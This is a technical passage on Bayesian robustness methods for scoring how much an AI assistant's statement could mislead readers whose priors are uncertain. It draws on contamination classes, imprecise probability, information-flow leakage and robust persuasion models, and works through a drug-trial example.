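A contamination class has one corner for each state, where q puts all its weight on that state. Reader A's class, with ε = 0.1, has three corners.

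| Contamination all on | Prior (strong, mixed, weak) | m | Change score | Final belief in the false states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.28, 0.36, 0.36 | 0.352 | +0.23 bits | 0.69 |
| Mixed | 0.18, 0.46, 0.36 | 0.402 | +0.42 bits | 0.73 |
| Weak (true) | 0.18, 0.36, 0.46 | 0.372 | +0.31 bits | 0.63 |

A reader in this class therefore loses between 0.23 and 0.42 bits, and ends up giving the two false states a total probability between 0.63 and 0.73. The reader who loses the least started with a higher probability on a strong record. A different reader, who started with a higher probability on a weak record, ends up giving the false states the lowest total probability.

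A posterior probability isn't linear in the prior, because calculating it involves dividing by m. The corner rule still works, since updating a mixture of two priors gives a mixture of their two posteriors, with extra weight on whichever prior made the utterance more likely. Huber's formulas for a contamination class follow from this. For any hypothesis H,

highest posterior of H = [(1 − ε) × m × P + ε × L] / [(1 − ε) × m + ε × L]

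lowest posterior of H = [(1 − ε) × m × P] / [(1 − ε) × m + ε × L′]

Here m is the average likelihood of the utterance under the reference prior, P is the posterior of H under that prior, L is the highest likelihood of any state in H, and L′ is the highest likelihood of any state outside it. The posterior of H is highest when all the contamination is on the state in H that best explains the utterance, and lowest when it is all on the state outside H that best explains it.

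In *Generalized moment theory and Bayesian robustness analysis for hierarchical mixture models*, Betrò, Bodini and Guglielmi (2006) keep larger problems manageable by rescaling each prior by its m, which makes the posterior linear and turns the search into a standard optimisation problem. They also show that some prior reaches the extreme using at most one more state than the set has constraints. With five constraints, for example, six states are enough, however many there are in total.

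The shortcut requires readers to share likelihoods, so it can fail for pragmatic readers, whose likelihoods change with their priors. In the example of Mary and Peter from Cremers and colleagues, "Mary came" has a change score of zero both for a reader with a prior of 0.62 that Peter came too and for a reader who is certain that he didn't. But a reader with a prior of 0.5 gains 0.41 bits. An evaluator who checked only the two ends of that set would wrongly conclude that the answer informed no one. For pragmatic readers, the evaluator also has to search the priors between the ends.

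### Surprising utterances give wide ranges

The same ε can produce a much wider range for some utterances than for others. In Huber's formulas, the reference prior contributes (1 − ε) × m, where m is the utterance's probability under that prior, and the contamination contributes up to ε times the highest likelihood. If m is very small, the contamination can dominate, and the range can be wide.

The 99%-reliable program from Clarkson and colleagues shows how much the range depends on the reader's prior. After a wrong report, a reader with an even prior loses 5.64 bits, and with ε at 0.1 the range is only 5.5 to 5.8. A reader who was 99% sure of the truth loses 0.99 bits, but with the same ε the range is 0.9 to 3.5. The confident reader gave the wrong report a probability of only 2%, so a little more doubt greatly changes how the reader takes it.

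In Sivaganesan's statistical example, the reference prior for an unknown quantity is a bell curve centred on 0 with a variance of 2, the measurement error has a variance of 1, ε is again 0.1, and every prior must have a single peak at 0. The posterior probability of the usual 95% interval stays between 0.945 and 0.951 when the measurement is 1, but ranges from 0.861 to 0.963 when the measurement is 3. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (Al-Labadi and Evans, 2015) shows more generally that certain Bayesian conclusions are robust when the data don't conflict with the prior and may not be when they do. An evaluator should therefore be most careful about the assumed prior when an utterance would have surprised the assumed reader.

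### The reversal level

An evaluator may have no good reason to set ε to 0.1 rather than 0.05 or 0.3. One solution is to find the smallest ε at which the verdict changes, called the *reversal level*.

For reader A, the lowest m in the class is (1 − ε) × 0.38 + ε × 0.1, with all the contamination on a strong record. The sentence stops being misleading when this falls to l*, which is 0.3. Solving for ε gives 0.08 / 0.28, or about 0.29. In general,

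reversal level of a misleading verdict = (m − l*) / (m − lowest likelihood)

reversal level of an informative verdict = (l* − m) / (highest likelihood − m)

The evaluator can do the same calculation for the other kinds of set, finding how much probability would have to move or by what factor the odds would have to change.

| Reference prior | Change score | Reversal level | Points that must move | Factor in the odds |
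|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | +0.34 bits | 0.29 | 16 | 3 |
| Reader B | −0.32 bits | 0.17 | 12 | 2 |
| Even | +0.15 bits | 0.14 | 7 | 1.5 |

The scores of readers A and B are nearly the same size, but the verdict for reader B is much easier to reverse. The size of a score is therefore a poor guide to how far an evaluator can trust its sign, so it makes sense to report the reversal level with the score. For "The best trial found a large benefit", the reversal level is 1 whenever the record is weak and the reference prior assigns a strong record nonzero probability, because no prior makes that sentence informative.

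Researchers in machine learning have developed a similar measure for classifiers, programs that assign cases to categories. In *Robustness quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) measure how far the probabilities a classifier has learned can be distorted before a particular prediction, such as a diagnosis, would change. They point out that this avoids the difficult task of estimating how wrong the probabilities are. In their experiments, the measure still identified reliable predictions when the training data were scarce or came from a different population, while standard measures of uncertainty did worse. *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025) describes a version based on contamination, and *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) also uses the smallest change that alters a prediction.

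Their contamination applies to the joint distribution of categories and observed features. The equivalent for utterances would contaminate the reader's joint probabilities for states and replies, which puts the likelihoods in doubt as well as the prior. For reader A, this lowers the reversal level from 0.29 to about 0.09. The most damaging contamination adds probability to the case where the record is weak and the assistant says that some trials found a benefit, which raises the likelihood of that sentence given a weak record from 0.30 to 0.43. An evaluator who is unsure how readers interpret the assistant should also report the lower reversal level.

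### Is the set as arbitrary as the prior?

A critic could object that the evaluator has only replaced one arbitrary choice with three, since someone has to choose the reference prior, the shape of the set and its size. The shape affects even the reversal level. The verdict on reader A fails at 0.29 if the evaluator contaminates the prior, but at 0.16 if the evaluator moves probability directly from mixed to strong. The levels differ because contamination takes the probability for a strong record from all three states in proportion to their prior probabilities, so some of it comes from states that affect the verdict less.

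The objection is correct that no set is neutral, and reversal levels are comparable only if they come from the same kind of set. But choosing a set commits the evaluator to less than choosing a single prior does. Any error in a single prior can affect the result, whereas the range reported for a set remains correct as long as the reader's prior is inside the set. A critic who thinks the evaluator has misjudged the audience can also use the reversal level to check whether the disagreement is large enough to matter.

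Using a set of priors also makes the result depend less on how the evaluator lists the states. Dividing one of the three states in two and giving all four equal probability could reverse the verdict on the assistant's sentence. The resulting priors on the original three states, such as (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), are the corners of the contamination class around the original even prior with ε at 1/4. An evaluator who can't decide which state to divide can therefore report the whole range, from −0.13 to +0.42 bits, and say that the sign is undetermined. Dividing a state still changes the range if the sentence has different likelihoods in the two halves, because the new state may have a lower or higher likelihood than any before it.

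Moreno, Martinez and Cano (1996), in *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions*, argue that people are usually less sure about extreme values than central ones, so they suggest starting with an ε of about 0.1 in the middle of the prior and 0.4 in its tails. They also use the range to decide which question to ask next. In one example, a prior fixes the probabilities of three intervals, and the posterior probability that a quantity is below zero has a range 0.14 wide. No number of further questions about the two outer intervals would narrow this range, but one question that divides the middle interval at zero narrows it to about 0.08.

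The same approach shows what to ask readers of the drug answer. Suppose reader A will answer only one question.

| Question | Reader A's answer | Range of change scores |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a weak record? | 0.4 | −0.74 to +0.68 bits |
| How likely is a strong record? | 0.2 | −0.21 to +0.74 bits |
| How likely is a mixed record? | 0.4 | 0 to +0.49 bits |

The question about the true state is the least useful of the three, though it is the obvious one to ask. After asking about a mixed record, the evaluator knows that the sentence doesn't help this reader, whatever else the reader believes.

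### When one reader's belief is a set

So far, a set of priors has represented many possible readers, each with one prior, so the top of the range is the loss of one of those readers. But a set can also represent the belief of one person who has no exact probability in mind. Someone asked about the chance of rain tomorrow might sincerely answer "between 50% and 70%" and have no reason to prefer any number in between. Philosophers and statisticians call such beliefs *imprecise*.

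The usual way to update an imprecise belief is the generalised Bayes rule, associated with the statistician Peter Walley. The person updates every prior in the set, and the resulting posteriors form the new belief. The arithmetic is the same as for a group of readers, but here there is only one reader, whose beliefs don't determine how much they have lost, so nobody has suffered the loss at the top of the range.

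Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, discuss *dilation*, in which making an observation leaves a belief less precise whatever is observed. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) repeats a standard example with two coin tosses. You know that each toss has a probability of exactly 1/2 of landing heads, but you know nothing about how the tosses are connected. The second might always match the first, always differ from it, or be independent of it.

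Let j be the probability that both tosses land heads, which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. If you learn that the first toss landed heads, your probability for heads on the second becomes j / (1/2), or 2j. If you learn that it landed tails, the probability becomes 1 − 2j. Both expressions can take any value from 0 to 1, so either result takes you from an exact probability of 1/2 to no opinion at all. If you had known that the tosses were independent, your probability would have stayed at 1/2.

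Testimony from a source of unknown reliability has the same structure. Suppose you give a drug an even chance of working, and a stranger is about to say either "It works" or "It doesn't", each with probability 1/2. If the stranger might be anything from always right to always wrong, then after either answer your probability that the drug works could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld note that dilation conflicts with Frank Ramsey and Good's result that free information is worth having before a decision. Before you learn anything, a ticket that pays $1 if the second coin lands heads is worth 50 cents to you. If you value things by the worst case in your set, the ticket is worth nothing after you hear the result of the first toss. A ticket on tails is then worth nothing too, so you would have reason to avoid hearing the result.

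Whether dilation counts as being misled depends on what "less accurate" means. Suppose that both coins landed heads and someone truthfully tells you about the first. The change score for the second toss is −1 bit if the tosses always match and infinite if they always differ. This range includes both gains and losses in accuracy, so it gives no grounds for saying that the remark moved you away from the truth. Counting dilation as misleading would also mean that a truthful report of tails would have misled you too. It seems better to describe dilation as a loss of precision and report it separately, much as Clarkson and colleagues separate a loss of certainty from a loss of accuracy. A loss of precision can still harm someone who has to make a decision.

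The conclusion is different if the set represents a group of people. Suppose they all give the second toss a probability of 1/2 but disagree about how the tosses are connected. When they hear about the first toss, their probabilities spread out between 0 and 1, as Alice's and Bob's did over the chess game. The remark misled some of them, because they actually moved away from the truth.

Other rules for updating avoid some of these results but have their own problems. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) compares several and finds that some can instead narrow a belief whatever the person learns, as if creating knowledge "out of thin air". The generalised Bayes rule never does this to someone who starts with the full range from 0 to 1. But under that rule, such a person can't learn from any evidence that is possible whether the hypothesis is true or false. So if an evaluator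 models a reader as completely open-minded by giving them this range, almost nothing can inform or mislead that reader.

### Scoring an imprecise belief

An evaluator might still want a single number for how accurate an imprecise belief is, to compare the belief before and after an utterance. For exact probabilities, proper scoring rules provide this number and reward honest reports. Several authors have proved that no similar rule exists for sets of probabilities. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) give a recent version of this result in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*. They call a rule proper if reporting one's real set scores at least as well as any other report according to every probability in that set. They show that a rule can be proper only if it gives every report the same score, so no proper rule rewards honesty.

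A yes-or-no question shows why. A report's expected score, plotted against the probability of "yes", is a straight line. People whose belief is the full range from 0 to 100% must do at least as well by reporting that range as by reporting "exactly 70%", whichever probability one uses, so the line for the full range can never be below the line for 70%. But people who believe exactly 70% must do at least as well by reporting that, so the two lines must meet at 70%. Two straight lines that meet there without crossing are the same line, so the two reports get the same score.

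Singh and colleagues also review earlier results. Seidenfeld and colleagues (2012) proved that any such rule for scoring imprecise forecasts must either give up the reward for honesty or let a more precise forecast outscore some imprecise ones whatever happens. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2015) argued that this can reward false precision. Konek replied that the impossibility reflects the nature of imprecise belief. He later proposed a family of rules that weigh the best case in the set against the worst, where the weight expresses an attitude to risk.

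Singh and colleagues propose involving whoever will use the forecast. If a farmer announces in advance that she will act on the midpoint of the forecaster's range, the forecaster knows how to compare reports. But a forecaster who believes "50% to 70%" can say "60%", which leads to the same decision and payment. So the farmer instead waits for the report and then randomly chooses how much weight to give each end of the range. If her best action differs for every probability, the forecaster does best by reporting both ends correctly.

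The theorem doesn't rule out every useful score, because an evaluator who simulates a reader doesn't need to give that reader an incentive to be honest. But no single number naturally replaces the logarithmic score, so the evaluator has to specify how the reader uses a set of probabilities to make a decision. For example, if a patient will take a drug only when the lowest probability that it works is above 60%, the evaluator should track that lowest probability. If the evaluator doesn't know how the reader decides, it is more honest to report the range of scores than a single number.

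### When the range covers everything

A range is informative only if the set of priors is reasonably tight. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) shows that some sets that look tight aren't. Its first example is a safe case, in which a bag contains 102 coins, one that always lands heads and 101 that are fair. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the trick coin is about 91%. Miscounting the bag as 100 coins, or slightly misjudging how fair the fair ones are, hardly changes this probability.

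When the possible observations form a continuum, a tiny change to the model can greatly change the estimate. In one example, a statistician wants to estimate the average of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1, and observes one value very close to 1/2. A standard model gives an estimate of 1/2. A second model cuts a tiny notch around the observed value in nearly every candidate distribution, which makes that observation a billion times less likely under those candidates. Only candidates whose average is close to 1 are left without the notch. The two models are almost identical because the notch is so narrow, but the second gives an estimate close to 1. If the candidates left without the notch are instead those whose average is close to 0, the estimate is close to 0.

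Owhadi and colleagues call this *brittleness* and prove that it is widespread. If an evaluator fixes any finite number of features of the prior, such as its average and spread, but leaves infinitely many open, the range of posterior answers typically covers every value the quantity could have. More data doesn't narrow this range. They describe the result as an extreme form of dilation.

Brittleness comes from changes in how likely the observation is. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) finds that the posterior is stable under small changes to the prior and explains why this doesn't contradict brittleness. For an evaluator with three states and fixed likelihoods, m always lies between the lowest and highest likelihood, so a small ε can't produce an arbitrary verdict unless m is tiny.

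Critics have questioned whether such contrived priors matter. When Owhadi and Scovel extended *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* to a different notion of robustness in an update, the statistician Christian Hennig commented that Bayesians could simply avoid the troublesome priors "because they look silly". Owhadi and Scovel agreed that a careful choice of prior is enough if the possible parameter values are bounded and the model is correct, but replied that if the model is wrong, even a smooth and sensible-looking prior can fail to be robust. They also agreed with another commenter that dividing the continuum into coarse enough pieces restores robustness, though one then learns less from the data.

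An AI assistant can give so many different long answers that they nearly form a continuum. Suppose the chance of it producing one particular 200-word answer is 1 in 10^60, whether the record is strong or weak. A second reader has nearly the same expectations as the first, but thinks the assistant would never give that exact answer about a weak record. Their expectations differ by about one part in 10^60, yet the answer leaves the first reader's beliefs unchanged and makes the second certain that the record isn't weak. *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (2026) reports the same difficulty for classifiers with continuous features, where the contamination measure typically gives every prediction a robustness of zero. An evaluator can avoid this by scoring a coarser description of the answer, such as the claims it makes and how strongly it makes them.

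Limiting the likelihoods by a factor instead of an absolute amount also helps. In one example, Owhadi and colleagues start with a probability of at most 1/2 and assume that the probability of the data is known to within a factor of α in either direction. The likelihood ratio can then be as high as α², so the highest posterior is α² / (1 + α²). When α is 1, every candidate makes the data equally likely, so the conclusion is perfectly robust but the data provide no information. When α is 2, the highest posterior is 0.8, and when α is 10 it is 0.99.

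These factors multiply when there are several observations. Suppose an evaluator scores a 20-sentence answer one sentence at a time and knows each likelihood to within 10%. If the best estimate is that the answer favours neither of two states, a reader with a prior of 1/2 could still have a posterior anywhere between 0.02 and 0.98.

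## The worst case over a family of readers

When ε is 1, a contamination class contains every possible prior, so the evaluator no longer has to defend a reference prior or the size of the set. The level score then has no upper bound. But if readers share the same likelihoods, the largest change score usually stays finite, and an evaluator can calculate it without knowing anyone's prior.

### The worst change score

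The change score is log2(m / l*), where m is an average of the likelihoods, weighted by the reader's prior. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so

worst change score = log2( highest likelihood in any state / likelihood in the true state )

The worst-case loss is log2(0.6 / 0.3), or 1 bit, for "Some trials found a benefit" said of a weak record, and log2(0.99 / 0.01), or 6.6 bits, for a wrong report from FLIP, the 99%-reliable program. No reader loses quite this much, because they would have to be certain of the false state that best fits the sentence, and would then have no probability on the truth to lose. But someone who gives a mixed record 90% and a weak one 10% comes close, losing 0.93 bits from the assistant's sentence.

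The score is zero exactly when no state makes the sentence more likely than the true state does. Suppose the likelihoods of "Most trials found no benefit" are 0.02 for a strong record, 0.1 for a mixed one and 0.4 for a weak one. If the record is weak, the sentence scores zero and can't mislead anyone about which of the three states is true.

Change scores add up over the sentences of an answer, but worst change scores don't, because the reader who loses most from one sentence may gain from the next. In the earlier example of two independent reports, each report alone has a worst score of log2(0.8 / 0.5), or 0.68 bits. But the two together are more likely in the true state than in either false one, so the worst score for the pair is zero. The sum of the sentences' worst scores is only an upper limit on the worst score for the whole answer, so an evaluator should score the whole answer if possible.

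For a question coarser than the full list of states, the worst score compares the highest likelihood among states that make the answer false with the lowest among states that make it true. If the record is weak and the reader asks whether it is mixed, the true answer "no" covers both strong and weak records. The worst loss is log2(0.6 / 0.1), or 2.6 bits, for a reader who thinks a record that isn't mixed is almost certainly strong. "The company stopped the trial early" has a likelihood of zero in one of the states in which the drug works, so if the drug does work, there is no limit to what a reader could lose on the question of whether it works.

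The formula also fails if readers' likelihoods depend on their priors. In the basic RSA model, the loss from hearing "some" when the truth is "all" grows without limit as the reader's prior for "all" shrinks. But if every reader thinks the speaker assumed an even prior, no reader can lose more than log2(3), or about 1.6 bits.

### Limits on what an output reveals

Researchers in computer security have a similar problem, since they rarely know what an attacker already believes about a secret. In the field of quantitative information flow, they describe an attacker by a prior and a *gain function*, which gives the value of each guess for each possible secret. Leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which seeing the system's output raises the attacker's expected gain. As Zarrabian and Sadeghi (2024), in *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow*, explain,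 one can take the worst case over priors, gain functions or both, and the result is called a *capacity*. If gains are never negative, the capacity over both has a simple formula:

capacity = log2( sum over all outputs of each output's highest likelihood )

Suppose the assistant says either "Some trials found a benefit" or something else. The highest likelihoods of these two replies across the states are 0.6 and 0.9, which add up to 1.5, so the capacity is 0.58 bits. A reader who considered the three states equally likely and had to guess the state would be right a third of the time before the reply and half the time after it, a 1.5-fold increase. Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues (2016) call this capacity the most robust estimate of leakage in *Compositional security and collateral leakage*.

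Capacity doesn't limit how much a single utterance can mislead. FLIP has a capacity of 0.99 bits, yet one wrong report can mislead a reader by 6.6 bits. Capacity averages over outputs, and FLIP is rarely wrong, so its wrong reports have little effect on the average.

Measures for single outputs come closer. Saeidian, Grosse and colleagues compare two of them in *Information Density Bounds for Privacy* (2024). *Pointwise maximal leakage* is the logarithm of the largest factor by which an output raises the probability of any state. *Pointwise maximal cost* is the logarithm of the largest factor by which it lowers the probability of any state. For the even-handed reader, the assistant's sentence raises the probability of a mixed record from 0.33 to 0.6, a leakage of 0.85 bits. It also lowers the probability of a strong record from 0.33 to 0.1, a cost of 1.74 bits. That cost equals the change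 score this reader would get if the record were strong.

In privacy research, both figures count as knowledge gained. An attacker who has to name a state that is *not* the true one, and who names "strong", would be wrong a third of the time before the sentence and a tenth of the time after it. For an evaluator of misleadingness, this fall in the probability of "strong" matters only if the record really is strong. The two kinds of measure can therefore disagree completely. For example, if "The record is weak" is true and readers treat it as conclusive, they learn the exact state without being misled.

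A guarantee from privacy research applies in full to misleading utterances. A system satisfies *local differential privacy* if no output is more than k times as likely for one secret as for another, for a chosen limit k. Saeidian and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when no output can lower any secret's probability by more than a factor of k, for any prior that rules nothing out. Earlier researchers had proved the same for increases. If a speaker keeps to k = 2, an utterance can therefore lower the probability a reader gives the truth by at most a factor of two, or one bit, whatever the truth is, but it can't raise that probability by more than one bit either.

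Such a guarantee also covers questions nobody specified in advance. Bordenabe and colleagues show that one can limit what a program reveals about other, correlated secrets without knowing what those secrets are. Their example is a user who has the same password for two websites, so learning one reveals the other. The same reasoning applies to losses. Suppose a reader wants to know whether the regulator will approve the drug, and the assistant's choice of words depends on that only through the trial record. The likelihood of the sentence given either answer is then a weighted average of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so no reader can lose more than log2(0.6 / 0.1), or 2.6 bits, on that question or any other of this kind.

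Limiting how much probability any state can lose also limits how much any state can gain, even for a single reader. Suppose the even-handed reader gives each of three states probability 1/3. If an answer may never halve any of these probabilities, each false state keeps at least 1/6, so the reader can never become more than 2/3 sure of the truth. The reverse doesn't hold, because an answer that rules out one state raises the other two probabilities by a factor of only 1.5 but lowers the third to zero.

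Some security researchers do compare the attacker's beliefs with the truth, as Clarkson and colleagues did. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, describe a program that reports whether a database contains a case of a disease, and gives the wrong answer a third of the time. The true answer is no, but the program reports yes. An attacker with no prior opinion becomes 2/3 confident of yes. An extra scrambling step then turns this "yes" into "no", and an attacker who sees only the final output is just 5/9 confident of no. The extra step makes the secret safer when measured by confidence, even though the attacker now guesses correctly instead of wrongly.

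Soares and colleagues therefore separate the attacker's belief from the *baseline* they judge it against, which can be the truth or the best available estimate of it. Leakage can then be negative, which they count as an improvement in privacy, though for a reader it would be harm. A baseline is useful to an evaluator who isn't sure of the truth. If the evaluator thinks the record is 80% likely to be weak and 20% likely to be mixed, the worst average change score for the assistant's sentence is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.8 bits.

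### Excluding extreme priors

Clarkson and colleagues require the attacker's prior to be *admissible*, meaning that it gives every possible secret at least a fixed fraction of its probability under a uniform prior. With three possible secrets and a fraction of 0.3, each secret gets at least 0.1. The admissible priors form a contamination class around the uniform prior. Without some restriction of this kind, an attacker could give the true secret zero probability. The attacker would then be infinitely inaccurate before seeing anything, and no later change could be measured.

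The restriction also keeps gains finite. When the program rejects an attacker's password guess, the attacker gains log2(1 / r) bits, where r is the probability the attacker had given to rejection. Without the restriction, an attacker who was nearly certain of the wrong password could gain any amount. Clarkson and colleagues show that with n possible passwords and a fraction f, r is at least f × (n − 1) / n. With 1,000 passwords, the gain is at most 6.6 bits if f is 0.01. If f is 1, the attacker must start with an even prior, and the gain is at most about 0.001 bits.

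This protection matters much less for losses, because the worst loss is already finite whenever the sentence is possible in the true state. When "Some trials found a benefit" describes a weak record, the restriction has these effects.

| Minimum probability for each state | Worst change score | Worst level score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.79 bits | 4.1 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.98 bits | 7.6 bits |
| 0.001 | 1.00 bits | 11.0 bits |
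| None | 1 bit | No limit |

An evaluator who uses the change score can therefore include nearly every reader with little downside. With the level score, the result depends almost entirely on the cutoff for including readers, since a reader who was nearly certain of a falsehood will usually remain badly wrong. The cutoff also depends on the list of states, because splitting a state in two changes what counts as an equal share.

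### Why silence gets a perfect score

The worst change score over all priors can't be negative, since the highest likelihood is never below the likelihood in the true state. An assistant that gives the same empty reply whatever the record shows gets a score of zero, and no sentence can beat it. (If the assistant goes quiet only when the news is bad, its silence is evidence like any other reply.)

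Informative sentences can also score zero, as "Most trials found no benefit" does for a weak record. But for a sentence to score zero in *every* state where the speaker uses it, the speaker must use it equally often in all of them. Speakers rarely do this, so nearly every informative sentence can mislead some conceivable reader in some state. Judging an assistant only by its worst change scores would therefore reward it for saying as little as possible.

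Privacy researchers faced a similar result. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2023) discusses a 2010 proof by Dwork and Naor that, under certain assumptions, any useful release of data discloses something to an observer with the right background knowledge. In Dwork and Naor's example, a database of heights yields the average height of Lithuanian women. Anyone who already knows that the broadcaster Terry Gross is two inches shorter than that average can then work out her exact height.

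Privacy researchers responded with weaker guarantees. Differential privacy ensures only that the published result would have been much the same without any one person's data. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues instead protect details specific to the dataset, while allowing a release to reveal general facts about the population. They also define a version of their guarantee that has to hold only for a chosen set of priors.

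The worst score also depends only on the reader who does worst, and ignores how many others gain or lose. For a weak record, "The best trial found a large benefit" has a worst change score of log2(0.3 / 0.2), or 0.58 bits, compared with 1 bit for "Some trials found a benefit". The first sentence therefore looks safer, although it informs nobody and the second helps readers like B.

### Making the worst case useful

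Limiting the family of readers can keep silence from scoring best. If the family is centered on reader B's prior with ε = 0.1, the highest possible m for the assistant's sentence is 0.9 × 0.24 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.276. The worst change score is then −0.12 bits, so the sentence informs every reader in the family and scores better than silence. If the family is centered on reader A's prior with the same ε, the worst score is +0.42 bits, and silence scores better. Silence also scores better for any family that includes both A and B. Limiting the family therefore helps only if the evaluator has good reason to exclude the readers whom the sentence would mislead.

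The evaluator can also require a minimum of information and then choose the sentence with the smallest worst loss that meets it. The requirement doesn't have to involve a prior. If the main danger is that patients will overestimate the drug, the evaluator could require a reply to at least double the odds of a weak record against a strong one. "Some trials found a benefit" triples them and qualifies. "The best trial found a large benefit" lowers them by a third, and silence leaves them unchanged, so both fail. "Most trials found no benefit" multiplies them by 20 and has a worst loss of zero, so it is the best choice. But the evaluator has to decide which false belief matters most and how strongly a reply must count against it.

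The evaluator could instead measure *regret*, which is how much less accurate the reader is than the best available sentence would have made them:

regret = log2( posterior of the truth after the best sentence / posterior of the truth after the actual sentence )

This uses the same baseline as Sobel's definition of deception. The reader's prior for the truth cancels, and the worst regret over all priors again depends only on likelihoods. When one sentence is best for every reader, we can find this worst regret by comparing, for each false state, how strongly the two sentences favour the truth over it. "Most trials found no benefit" multiplies the odds of a weak record against a mixed one by 4, and "Some trials found a benefit" halves them. The ratio is 8, so a reader who was nearly sure of a mixed record has a regret of almost 3 bits.

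Of the four replies below, "Most trials found no benefit" is the best for every reader when the record is weak.

| Reply | Worst change score | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|
| "Most trials found no benefit" | 0 | 0 |
| "Some trials found a benefit" | 1 bit | 3.0 bits |
| No reply | 0 | 4.3 bits |
| "The best trial found a large benefit" | 0.58 bits | 4.9 bits |

Silence now ranks third, because it does not correct a reader who was nearly sure of a strong record. The two sentences that mention a benefit also swap ranks.

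Regret depends heavily on which sentences the evaluator considers available. The strictest comparison is with full disclosure, which would leave the reader certain of the truth. The numerator is then 1, and regret becomes log2(1 / posterior of the truth), which is the level score. After "Some trials found a benefit", this regret is 1.66 bits for reader A and 2.0 for reader B. Over all priors, it has no upper limit for any reply that leaves some doubt, so the evaluator can't use it to rank such replies without also restricting the family.

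Reader B has the larger regret, even though the sentence helped B. This is reasonable if the assistant could easily have told B the whole truth and chose not to, but unreasonable if no sentence of acceptable length would have convinced B.

Economists have applied regret to speakers too. *Persuasion without Priors* (2022) considers a sender who may not know how likely the states are or what the receiver believes or wants. The sender minimises its largest possible regret, where regret is how far it falls short of what it could have achieved if it had known all these things but not the state itself.

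An example in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) shows how much the choice of criterion can matter. A job candidate, who is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified, controls what a recruiter learns by choosing her referees. A long-term contract is worth 1 to her and a short-term contract 0.1, but she doesn't know whether the recruiter would ever offer a long-term one. Her worst-case payoff is highest if good references leave the recruiter 75% sure that she is qualified, which is just enough for a short-term contract. This gives her an expected payoff of 0.067. Revealing the truth would give her 0.05 if the recruiter offers only short-term contracts, but 0.5 if the recruiter is willing to offer a long-term one. Her regret could therefore exceed 0.4 under the cautious plan, but would stay below 0.1 under full disclosure.

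### Speakers who don't know their audience

In *Bayesian persuasion*, a model that Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011, a sender commits in advance to a rule for what to say in each state. The receiver knows this rule, updates by Bayes' theorem and chooses an action. The sender usually wants the same action whatever the state is. Several economists have worked out what the sender should do without knowing the receiver's prior, but they guard against the worst case for the sender rather than for the receiver.

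In *Data-Driven Persuasion*, Rosenthal (2025) describes a new prosecutor who knows only that a court convicts 40% of defendants. The judge knows what share of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If earlier prosecutors were as zealous as possible, only half of those convicted were guilty, so 20% of all defendants were guilty. If they were as reluctant as possible, everyone convicted and half of those acquitted were guilty, so 70% of all defendants were guilty. The new prosecutor's safest plan is to assume 20%, and to recommend convicting every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent ones. This guarantees a conviction rate of at least 40%, and the rate is 77.5% if 70% of defendants are guilty.

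The prosecutor's recommendation to convict has a likelihood of 1 if the defendant is guilty and 0.25 if the defendant is innocent. When the defendant is innocent, the recommendation makes a judge who starts at 20% for guilt lose 0.68 bits and a judge who starts at 70% lose 1.63 bits. The sceptical judge, whom the prosecutor fears most, is the hardest to persuade and therefore loses less than the judge who already leaned towards guilt. Protecting the prosecutor against the sceptical judge does nothing to protect the other judge from being misled.

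With two states, the sender can prepare for a single worst prior, as this prosecutor does. With more states, the worst prior depends on what the sender plans to say. Kosterina (2022), in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, studies this problem for a contamination class of priors. If the sender knows nothing about the receiver's prior, the worst receiver is certain that the sender's preferred action is wrong, and no rule achieves anything. If the sender knows a little more, the best rule is to hedge.

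In one of Kosterina's examples, the state is 0, 1 or 2, and the receiver acts only if the expected state is at least 1.6. If the receiver's prior is known to be (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), the sender can recommend acting every time in states 1 and 2 and an eighth of the time in state 0. If the prior might instead be either (0, 1/2, 1/2) or (1/2, 0, 1/2), the sender can persuade the receiver in both cases with the same recommendation rule, which is to recommend acting every time in state 2, two thirds of the time in state 1 and a quarter of the time in state 0.

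By the worst change score, a receiver can lose up to 3 bits from a recommendation in state 0 and none in state 1 under the first rule. Under the second rule, which hedges, a receiver can lose up to 2 bits in state 0 and 0.58 bits in state 1. Hedging lowers the largest possible loss, but the recommendation misleads some receivers in two states instead of one, and the sender makes it twice as often in state 0.

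Kosterina finds that greater ignorance of the receiver's prior always hurts the sender but can either help or hurt the receiver. It helps the receiver if the sender already recommends action some of the time in every state. A receiver also does better with an ignorant sender than with one who knows the receiver's prior exactly. Kosterina takes this as a possible reason to tell prosecutors little about the judge they will face. But ignorance can lead a prosecutor to seek to convict some completely innocent defendants, in cases where a prosecutor who shared the judge's known prior would seek to convict none.

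A sender who deals with the same kind of receiver repeatedly can learn the prior. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) describes an existing method that estimates the prior and then adjusts the rule so that it still persuades every receiver whose prior is close to the estimate. The paper leaves open whether a similar method exists when receivers also update in a biased way and the sender knows neither the prior nor the size of the bias.

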